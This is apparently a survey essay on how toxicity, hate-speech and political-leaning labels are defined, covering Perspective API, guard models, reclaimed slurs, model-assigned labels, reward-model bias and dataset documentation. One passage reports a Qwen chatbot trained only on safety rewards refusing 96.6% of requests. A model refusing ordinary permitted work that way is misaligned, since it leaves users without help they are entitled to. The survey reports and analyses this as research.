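*Antisemitic Messages* (2023) describes a way to keep a definition separate from annotators' own opinions. Annotators labelled tweets under the IHRA definition and had to name the part that applied. If they thought a tweet was antisemitic but no part applied, they labelled it "not antisemitic" and ticked a box to show that they disagreed with the definition. Later users can therefore see which tweets the annotators would have labelled differently. This could matter for distortions of the Holocaust, most of which fall outside the IHRA definition,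 according to the paper.

### The rise of Perspective API

In 2017, Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective, a service that gives text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It was free and fast, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *The New York Times* used it to help moderate comments.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that had used or studied it.

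| Main use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing it with other classifiers | 83 |
| Testing language models | 61 |
| Measuring abuse in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering text used to train language models | 29 |
| Criticising the tool itself | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 used Perspective as their measuring instrument, so its mistakes could affect their findings. The division by type of use is approximate because one researcher sorted the papers, and the labels from a language model used as a check matched the researcher's only 80% of the time.

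Under Jigsaw's published definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make people leave a discussion". According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for annotators required only one of these conditions. A witty insult that attracts a hundred replies would be toxic under the instructions but not under the published definition. Suppose 10% of comments are rude, 6% would drive people away, and 4% meet both conditions. The published definition covers 4% of comments, while the instructions cover 10% + 6% − 4% = 12%. Jigsaw trained Perspective on labels based on the looser rule but showed users the stricter one.

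The scores were also easy to misread. Researchers often treated every comment scoring above 0.7 as toxic, but Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Even if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean only about an 11% chance on a website where 5% of comments are toxic, because Bayes' rule gives odds of 7/3 × 5/95, or about 0.12.

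### What happened when Jigsaw retrained it?

Slurs and coded insults change, so Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective. But it didn't publish a log of changes or let users keep an earlier version. It announced updates only in an online group, and said it couldn't announce them all.

Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Pozzobon and others that measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments that researchers give to language models to see whether the models continue them with abusive text. When Pozzobon's team rescored the fragments, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%, which implies that about 20,000 were labelled toxic at first.

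The fragments hadn't changed. A company that compared its new chatbot's scores with published scores for an older one might have reported progress that came entirely from the update. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

The later version may have been more accurate. Jigsaw's early tests had found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Jigsaw published this finding and held a public competition to address the problem. But it disclosed little about who the annotators were or how they labelled, so outsiders can measure Perspective's biases but cannot trace them to particular annotators, instructions or texts.

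Perspective ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites less demand for a standalone tool of this kind and says the company won't directly help users move to another. After that date, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective or check an old result. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets.

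Perspective's influence will outlast the service. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on the data Jigsaw released for its public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

### Using the same tool to label, filter and grade

Researchers used Perspective to label training data, then tested the resulting classifiers against Perspective's scores. Suppose Perspective is wrong about 100 posts in a set of 1,000. A classifier that copies it perfectly will score 100% on this test, while one that judges every post correctly will score 90%. A developer who trusts the test will therefore choose the classifier that repeats Perspective's errors.

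Google and DeepMind also reported using Perspective to remove toxic text before training language models. Perspective flags harmless African American English too often, so this filtering removes a larger share of the dialect than of other English. For example, a collection might have 10,000 harmless posts in the dialect and 90,000 in other English. If the filter wrongly removes 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, the dialect's share falls from 10% to 8.6%. A model trained on the remaining posts will probably use the dialect less. If Perspective then grades the model's output, the model may score better for avoiding harmless language that Perspective wrongly flags.

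Hartmann and colleagues document that developers took each of these steps, and they cite research showing that such filters remove more text from minority groups. They haven't measured how much the full cycle magnifies the original errors. They also point out that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than competitors did about their own tools, so the criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse.

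### How do guard models define harm?

Guard models are classifiers that check what people type into a chatbot and how the chatbot replies. Some platforms are also considering them as replacements for Perspective. The table draws on descriptions by Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, and by Hartmann and colleagues.

| Guard model | Developer | Harm categories | Definition of hate | Output |
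|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 14, from the industry and research group MLCommons | Demeaning or dehumanising people because of sensitive personal characteristics | Safe or unsafe, with a category |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 4 | Attacks on identity or protected traits, including racial slurs; positive references are allowed | Probability that the text breaks a written policy |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 13 | None given for its category "toxic language and hate speech" | Yes or no to whether a request is harmful, an answer is harmful, and an answer is a refusal |
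| Omni-Moderation | OpenAI | 13 | Expressing, inciting or promoting hate on listed grounds, including caste | A score for each category |

These definitions can lead to different results for the same text. Read literally, Llama Guard's definition doesn't count a slur used affectionately between friends as hate, because the slur demeans nobody, but ShieldGemma's policy mentions racial slurs. WildGuard's category has no definition to check, and its output doesn't identify which category led to a flag.

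Qwen (2025), the AI team at the Chinese company Alibaba, introduced another guard model, Qwen3Guard. Qwen defines one of the model's categories, "politically sensitive topics", as deliberately spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. Qwen tested several guard models on its own set of Chinese prompts about such topics. The largest version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 88.6 in its stricter mode, compared with 19.8 for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8 for WildGuard.

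A poor grasp of Chinese probably doesn't explain most of this gap, because WildGuard scored 82.0 and Llama Guard 3 scored 70.3 on a Chinese translation of WildGuard's own test. More likely, their policies don't treat many of these political prompts as harmful. The scores don't show whether the prompts contain demonstrable falsehoods, as the definition requires, or statements that Chinese regulators would object to for other reasons.

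### Why the tests disagree

Qwen also found that public tests of guard models follow inconsistent policies. Qwen3Guard labels borderline cases "controversial". Its strict mode counts them as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe. The table gives F1 scores on two sets of English prompts.

| Guard model | Aegis test | OpenAI moderation test |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 70.3 | 82.1 |
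| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), strict | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), loose | 76.0 | 81.3 |

Aegis has a stricter policy than OpenAI's test. WildGuard scores much better than ShieldGemma on one of these tests and much worse on the other. Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose produces a similar reversal, even though the model stays the same. Much of each score therefore depends on whether the guard model and the test count the same content as harmful.

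This also affects Qwen's headline result. Qwen reports an average score of 90.0 across seven tests of English prompts, compared with 87.0 for the best competitor, PolyGuard, but it used whichever mode scored better on each test. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's. A company using the guard model has to choose a mode without test scores to show which will do better.

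Prompts caused more inconsistency than answers did. Qwen suggests that some test designers allow a borderline question because the chatbot may answer it safely, while others want to block it before it reaches the chatbot.

Moderation systems also differ in how they treat particular groups and words. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and several chatbots, and found systematic differences in what they counted as harmful across 125 groups. The Annenberg School for Communication gives the example of sentences that call everyone described by a slur "great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the positive message.

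### The audit of reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them by using it as a sign of pride or friendship. Chance and Chang tested the four guard models in the first table, four general-purpose models and Perspective on 300 posts. Each post contained a slur against Black people, gay people or women, with equal numbers for each group. At least five members of the group it targeted had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory.

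None of the systems agreed reliably with the community's majority view. Across all three slurs, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest on the slur against women and lowest on the one against Black people, where nearly every system did worse than chance. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only two OpenAI systems did better than that, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

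WildGuard classified every post containing a reclaimed slur as harmful. Llama Guard 3 also flagged many of them, especially those with slurs against Black or gay people, although its written definition of hate does not cover such posts. As with Perspective, the published definition does not reliably predict how the classifier behaves.

The comparison put the guard models at a disadvantage to the annotators. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, whereas WildGuard and Llama Guard received only the post. Chance and Chang counted any flag as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, even though a guard model might have flagged the post for something else. WildGuard's developers designed it for chatbot requests, not social media posts. These differences probably lowered the scores, but a platform that used the same models on ordinary posts would face the same problems.

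Changing the written policy helped in some cases. When Chance and Chang revised ShieldGemma's policy to allow reclaimed language, its F1 score for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the change could let more abuse through.

### What happens when a model assigns the labels?

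A researcher who asks a chatbot "Is this post hateful?" without defining the word gets an answer that depends on the chatbot's training, including its developer's policies. The researcher may then publish the answers in a dataset column called "hateful". Someone who trains a classifier on that column adopts those policies, possibly without knowing which chatbot assigned the labels.

A definition in the prompt can change the label a model gives. In one example from Halevy and colleagues, GPT-4o didn't identify an incident as antisemitic from the description alone, but labelled it correctly once it had definitions of specific kinds of harm. A dataset's users therefore need the prompt as well as the model's name to know what a label means.

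Qwen3Guard learned some of its judgements about harm from other models. Qwen assembled more than 1.19 million training examples and had several of its own language models vote on the labels for those that people hadn't annotated. On a sample with human labels, the vote achieved an F1 score above 0.9. Qwen also trained stricter and more lenient versions of the guard model and labelled examples "controversial" where they disagreed, so that label doesn't directly record disagreement among people.

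Qwen then used the guard model to train a chatbot. When rewarded only for safe answers, the chatbot refused 96.6% of requests in one mode, up from 12.9%. Adding a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing reduced this to 5.3%. Qwen checked the results with models other than the guard model used in training. One of its larger language models classified 86.5% of the final chatbot's answers as safe, while WildGuard classified 98.1% as safe. The apparent rate of unsafe answers was therefore 13.5% or 1.9%, depending on the judge.

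### Measured errors in models' labels

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) compared labels from three small open models with human labels on existing sets of tweets. The table shows results from prompts that only stated the task.

| Labels from | Tweets opposing abortion | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67.5% | 43.0% |
| Zephyr | 27.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 43.9% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43.9% | 70.6% |

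All three models greatly undercounted tweets that opposed abortion and labelled too many tweets as taking no side. Kotte calls this neutrality bias. A researcher who relied on Zephyr would conclude that about a quarter of the tweets opposed abortion, while human labellers judged that two-thirds did.

Ordinary mistakes could explain much of the shortfall for Mistral and Qwen2.5, because errors tend to shrink the largest category. Suppose a model labels 60% of tweets in each category correctly and divides its errors evenly between the other two labels. It would report opposition in 0.675 × 0.6 + 0.325 × 0.2 = 47% of tweets, close to the 43.9% observed. Zephyr's result is harder to explain this way, since choosing at random among the three labels would give 33%. Testing the models on a topic where most tweets were in favour would help show whether they avoid strong opinions in general or conservative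 ones in particular.

Zephyr's total for hateful tweets is exactly right, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others as hateful.

Kotte tested only 280 tweets about abortion, and the three models differ in too many ways for the study to show that their developers' safety training caused the errors. Adding instructions about safety and fairness made Mistral report even less opposition (37.1%) but made Qwen2.5 report slightly more (46.1%).

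A much larger study found that labelling errors often change researchers' conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses (*Large Language Model Hacking*, 2025). Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. With some models and prompts, the risk exceeded 65% for tasks such as classifying political ideology, compared with 5% for detecting humour. More capable models made fewer errors, so today's models would probably do better, but highly accurate models in the study still led to some false conclusions.

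Researchers can also choose a model and prompt that give the answer they want. By trying different models and slightly reworded prompts, Baumann and colleagues could make 68.3% of real differences appear reversed. A reader who saw only the final labels would be unlikely to notice.

### The case for shared definitions

Researchers and platforms have good reasons to use the same definition. If two teams measure abuse on different websites with their own definitions, they can't tell whether one website has more abuse or one definition is broader. *Digital Guardians* (2025) had this problem when it compared GPT-4, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service on comments from German newspapers. The dataset and the two moderation services all used different definitions, so a low score might reflect a difference in what counts as hate speech instead of poor detection.

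Shared tools also save money. A small newspaper that couldn't afford to hire annotators and train a classifier could use Perspective for free. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective detected hate speech poorly in realistic conditions but still did better than classifiers built by academics, so researchers who built their own might have got worse results. Wide use gives more people a chance to find a tool's mistakes.

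Fasching and Lelkes argue that moderation seems arbitrary to users when different systems make different decisions about the same content. A common standard would reduce this problem, but any mistake in it would spread to every system that adopted it. If every platform used WildGuard, people who reclaim a slur would be flagged wherever they posted it.

A shared definition can come from many groups instead of one company. People from industry, universities, government and civil society wrote the MLCommons categories that Llama Guard 3 uses. Korre and colleagues encourage researchers to choose established definitions that suit the culture and purpose instead of inventing new ones unnecessarily.

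Results from a shared tool are comparable only if the tool stays the same or its users know which version they have. Two studies could use Perspective with the same cutoff and still measure different things if Jigsaw retrained it between them.

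## Do reward models acquire political leanings from their training data?

Annotators affect a reward model's political leaning, but the model can also acquire one without any political labels. A leaning would spread widely, because a reward model's scores can influence every answer a chatbot learns to give. Researchers who give chatbots political questionnaires usually find that the answers lean left. According to Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the dominant explanation is that annotators' preferences carry Western liberal values into training.

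Political leaning is hard to measure. Debevc and colleagues gave eight models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, in 14 languages, varying the wording and answer format. Most models scored as left-wing and libertarian on average, but the scores depended heavily on the language, the instructions and the format. A model that answers at random scores near the centre, which can be mistaken for a moderate leaning.

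### Who supplies the preferences?

OpenAI described its annotators in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers about 75% of the time or more.

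The chosen contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group from the same companies, hired without the test, agreed on 77.3%, so the screening doesn't seem to have made the team unusually uniform. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so there was no majority to outvote an unusual choice.

Of the nineteen contractors who answered a voluntary survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. These figures make it less likely that a Western outlook came mainly from the contractors' own backgrounds, although nationality doesn't reveal anyone's politics. OpenAI's researchers had more opportunity to introduce one, because they chose the contractors, wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that the model reflects their preferences too.

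OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and its researchers suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. OpenAI also told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, then reversed that order for the final evaluation. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta told the people who wrote example answers to put harmlessness first whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic response. The same annotator could therefore favour a frank answer to a risky question under OpenAI's training instructions and a cautious one under Meta's.

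OpenAI also checked whether its reward models had merely learned individual contractors' tastes. It divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four, and tested how well they predicted the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels were in the training data, so the reward models had mostly learned preferences that the groups shared. This test could not detect a political view common to the whole team.

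NVIDIA named its labelling companies and described its guidelines in 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI released the training data for its OLMo 3 models. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) quotes a Meta statement about its latest Llama models, which acknowledged that leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics. The paper argues that the usual training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness themselves correlate with left-leaning principles. If so, the guidelines could produce a political leaning whatever the annotators' politics. A partial test is whether a reward model trained only to recognise facts, with no instructions about harm, still leans left.

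### Twelve reward models trained on facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They first had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs and a more sustainable future, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for it "distort the market and waste taxpayer money".

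The researchers scored these statements with three open reward models, from the OpenAssistant, RAFT and UltraRM projects, that were trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider for larger models, but the three also differed in their data and training methods, so size may not be the reason.

Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models to prefer true answers to false ones. They used four datasets: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by other language models. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the gap was usually larger in the larger models.

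Hardly any of the training data was political. A keyword search followed by a manual check found political content in about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others, and a second check with GPT-3.5 also found little. One such item was a science question about the main cause of recent global warming. Before training, the researchers removed the political items they had found.

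The 12 results all come from Pythia models and only four datasets, so they aren't independent of one another. If something in Pythia's earlier training associates left-leaning statements with truth, all 12 could show the effect.

The direction also varied by topic. In the next table, negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher, and positive numbers mean that right-leaning ones did. Each figure is the sum of a topic's published coefficient and the overall effect of political leaning. The two columns use different reward scales, so sizes are comparable only within a column.

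| Topic | Open reward models | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Taxation is the only topic in the table on which both sets of models favoured right-leaning statements. If the topic estimates are independent, the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of roughly 0.12 in the open models' figure, so their preference could easily be chance. The models trained on facts showed a smaller preference, but it is more convincing because the equivalent uncertainty is about 0.01. These models favoured right-leaning statements on the death penalty even more clearly.

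The test statements are a weak point. Two of the researchers read samples and found no inappropriate positions, but GPT-3.5 may have expressed one side's views more naturally than the other's. When the researchers asked a small language model to classify the statements, it gave the intended label an average probability of 0.81 for left-leaning statements and 0.65 for right-leaning ones. In some pairs, including the one on clean energy, the right-leaning statement also sounds more negative, so a reward model might score it lower for its tone alone. The study covers American politics and models that are now old and small, so its figures are a poor guide to how far current systems lean, if they do.

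### Why would training on facts produce a political leaning?

The labels in these datasets recorded whether an answer was true, and the researchers had removed the political questions they found. So annotators' political preferences can't be the whole cause of the leaning.

Left-leaning statements in the test may have been accurate more often, which could explain some of the gap on climate change, where political positions often rest on claims about science. This explanation is less convincing for labour unions, where the models trained on facts showed their largest left-leaning gap, because no scientific finding settles whether unions are good for a country. Many of the test statements are also about what people or governments should do, so they can't simply be true or false.

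Writing style could also explain the leaning, if the true answers were worded like left-leaning statements. For instance, if false answers and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a model could learn to penalise the word. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that used only sequences of up to three words. On the dataset of facts written by language models, the classifier reproduced the leaning, so style may well explain that result. On the other three datasets, its scores were not clearly related to those of the reward models.

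A three-word window can miss features such as tone or structure, to which reward models can be very sensitive. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness correlated on average at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Training can therefore strengthen a stylistic preference that the annotators didn't hold, and any political leaning that goes with the style would grow too.

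The remaining explanation is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, called the base model. If reliable sources in those documents tended to express left-leaning views, the base model could associate those views with reliability. Training the reward model to score true statements higher might then also raise its scores for left-leaning statements.

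Even unrelated training can change a model's political answers. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies' political answers differed considerably from the original model's, but they usually changed in similar ways and without a clear direction. A shift after factual training is therefore weak evidence that facts favour one side. The consistency of the results in Fulay and colleagues' study still needs explaining, and the shared base model is an obvious candidate.

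### Same labels, different pretraining

Researchers can test the effect of pretraining by changing the pretraining text while keeping the labels fixed. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained copies of RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on either left-wing or right-wing news and Reddit posts, with likely hate speech filtered out. They then trained every copy to detect hate speech and misinformation using the same labels.

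| Extra pretraining text | Hate speech against Black people | Hate speech against white people | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 89.9 | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 89.8 | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| Right-wing news | 88.8 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| Right-wing Reddit | 88.0 | 86.9 | 86.0 |

These are detection scores out of 100. Models trained on left-wing text were better at detecting hate speech against Black people, and those trained on right-wing text were slightly better at detecting it against white people. The pattern is less clear for hate speech against men, which the right-wing news model detected best and the right-wing Reddit model worst. For misinformation, each side's models were stricter with the other side's news outlets. Both left-wing models missed an example containing inaccurate comments by Bernie Sanders, and both right-wing models missed one containing inaccurate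 comments by Donald Trump.

The gaps are small, but different labels can't have caused them. The scores measure agreement with the labels in the test data, so they don't show that left-wing pretraining makes a model more accurate in general.

Most of the extra pretraining changed the models' politics only modestly. The largest change came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the Political Compass's social scale (−10 is most liberal, 10 most conservative). More text and more rounds of training did not push the models to the extremes.

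Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested reward models directly by having each one score every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. The prompts included "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, Christian and others found that one reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while another, built on Meta's Llama by the same developer with the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

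A new study compared ten leading open reward models on 54 prompts. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, while models built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the base models, before any preference training.

They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and stopped closing about a third of the way through. With another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons were enough to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but a model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that much training. Another pair of reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method was designed to preserve parts of the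 base model.

The Llama reward models also favoured words about authority and fairness, while the Gemma ones favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Psychologists associate care and fairness more with liberals and the other three more with conservatives, so each family favoured a mix of left- and right-leaning values. The study shows that preference labels may not erase what a reward model inherits, but it doesn't show whether a left-wing leaning persists in the same way.

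The 2026 experiments make pretraining a more plausible explanation for the results of Fulay and colleagues. Their set of machine-written facts supplied only about 2,000 pairs of statements. If so little training has the same effect as it did in the 2026 experiments, much of the base model's influence would remain.

### How political is the training text?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples of the training data for three open model families by political leaning. About 6% of the documents in the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia, leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.55 to 1. The ratios in the other pretraining collections ranged from 1.66 to 2.27.

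OLMo 3's later training data contained less political material, but it was more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1 in its example conversations and 4.46 to 1 in its preference data. These counts don't show whether the preference labels favoured left-leaning answers, but they show that the material being compared can be skewed before anyone chooses between answers.

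The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in a test on news articles, so it may have underestimated the imbalance toward the left. A separate count based on the political ratings of news outlets also showed a left-leaning imbalance in three of the pretraining collections.

Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, but this is not strong evidence that the models copied their data. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, and the positions in the four pretraining collections were so similar that their average correlation with one another was 0.96. A model could therefore match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

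Fulay and colleagues' Pythia reward models may not have simply inherited their political leanings from the base model. The version of Pythia that Ceron and colleagues tested gave answers that slightly favoured restricting migration, while the reward models trained on facts scored left-leaning statements about immigration higher than right-leaning ones. But Pythia's answers were often invalid, so they are an unreliable measure of its leanings. The factual training may also have activated associations that the base model's direct answers didn't reveal.

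The evidence on later training is mixed. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and others in which base models moved left after training on human feedback. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already took the same side on each issue as its later versions, which differed mainly in how strongly they took it. The effect of preference training may therefore depend on the model and how its developer trained it.

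### Whose opinions do reward models match?

A left-leaning score on paired statements doesn't mean that a reward model agrees with left-wing voters in general. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with survey answers from 60 groups of Americans. The 493 questions came from the Pew Research Center and covered subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships.

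For each question, Elle scored every possible answer with the reward model and converted the scores into probabilities. When the *N* answers had a natural order, the match between the model and a group on one question was

match = 1 − distance / (*N* − 1),

where the distance is how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other. Elle then averaged the matches over all questions. A result of 1 means identical distributions.

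The reward models ranked the groups fairly similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. They best matched people from the American South who had less formal education. Low earners and people who chose "other" as their political party also ranked well, while people with strong political ideologies tended to rank poorly.

This seems hard to reconcile with a left-wing leaning, especially as Elle and Fulay et al. both tested OpenAssistant and UltraRM reward models. But the survey covers many subjects outside party politics, and a model scores better on the measure if it is undecided when a group is divided. The next table shows the scores of a reward model that has no opinion and gives each of four ordered answers 25%.

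| Group's answers | Match with the undecided model |
|---|---|
| 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% | 0.95 |
| 70%, 20%, 5%, 5% | 0.65 |

The model would appear to represent the first group much better, even though it gives every answer the same score. Some of the groups at the top of Elle's ranking may be there because their members disagree with one another. The size of the gaps between reward scores also affects the result, since shrinking them all makes the probabilities more even without changing which answer scores highest. A chatbot's training depends on which answers score higher, so a high match on this measure doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will express the group's majority opinion.

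Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of a person to the prompt, telling the model to answer as a member of a group, or including a question and answer about the person's identity. The effects were very small (0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched a group better without the added text. Reward models learn from comparisons of which answers people preferred, and these comparisons may seldom show that the best answer depends on who is asking. Elle collected most of the data between July and September 2024, so newer models may respond better to steering.

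Later work on language models used as judges suggests another reason such prompts fail. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that adding a demographic profile tended to shift all of a judge's ratings in one direction, whatever the group thought. Judges initially rated texts as less polite than people did, so an upward shift brought their politeness ratings closer to people's. But only 5 of the 11 profiles shifted the ratings in the direction in which that group differed from everyone else. A judge can therefore seem to represent a group better because the profile corrected a general error.

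### What happens when only the labellers change?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, came close to isolating the annotators' effect. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. They trained copies of seven language models on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group. They trained the models directly on these preferences, without a separate reward model.

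Conservatives rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The annotators' politics and gender therefore had a measurable effect on the models, though neither score measures political opinion.

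The models trained on liberals' ratings may have done better partly because GPT-4o-mini, which scored the final answers, judged emotional awareness as liberals did. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, so its disagreements with them could account for a gap of this size. The groups also probably rated somewhat different sets of answers, because each answer received only about three ratings in total.

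The researchers' choices mattered about as much as the raters' gender. Training on the full five-point toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 4.4 points more than training on the same ratings converted to yes or no, a slightly larger difference than the one between women's and men's ratings.

Changing only the labelling guidelines would test the influence of the organisation that writes them. Röttger and colleagues did this with hate speech, but they measured agreement between annotators, not a model's politics. OpenAI's InstructGPT team called for more research on how different instructions affect the labels and the resulting model.

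### Could working conditions affect the labels?

An annotator's judgement may also change during a shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who work under prolonged stress may start to prefer different answers, perhaps those that offer immediate and intense emotional support. The paper is about stress rather than politics, but the same reasoning applies to any influence that many annotators share.

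Suppose rested annotators choose a comforting answer over a plain one 50% of the time, and stressed annotators choose it 70% of the time. If stressed annotators supply 40% of the labels, the comforting answer wins 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58% of comparisons. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss would score it about 0.32 points higher than the plain one. As with any view annotators share, collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the effect.

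Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose five testable predictions and a pilot study, but they haven't yet tested the idea. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, whose work differs from comparing chatbot answers. Their pilot would look for signs of the effect in the answers of public models, but those signs could have other causes, such as the guidelines or the base model.

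A more direct test would compare the same annotators' choices under different conditions. But public preference datasets don't reliably identify individual annotators, and they usually leave out workloads, breaks and what people had labelled beforehand.

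## Does dataset documentation show whose judgement the labels record?

The missing records of annotators' workloads are part of a wider gap. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard formats for describing a dataset, but most cover individual annotators in more detail than the organisation that set the labelling rules.

### What do the main formats cover?

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The dataset's creators record why they made it, for which organisation, who funded it, who collected the data and what the collectors were paid. The datasheet includes a question about each item's label, but none about the definition or instructions behind the label.

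Datasheets work well when a dataset's creators assign the labels themselves, but less well when they take the labels from someone else. A datasheet for LIAR, the collection of PolitiFact verdicts, would give Wang's university as the organisation and whoever paid for the research as the funder. It would list PolitiFact as a source, but no question covers PolitiFact's purpose, its funding or how it chooses claims.

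In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. A dataset's creators describe the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and training of the annotators and of the people who wrote the annotation guidelines. The guideline writers matter a lot when annotators apply someone else's rule. Under the proposal, anyone who builds on an existing dataset should attach its data statement, which would preserve the record of who labelled the data at each stage if every earlier creator had written one.

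CrowdWorkSheets, the format that Díaz and colleagues proposed for documenting crowdsourced labels, requires dataset creators to report the exact instructions given to annotators. Creators must also explain which perspectives they favoured or screened out, and which definitions would make the dataset less useful if they changed.

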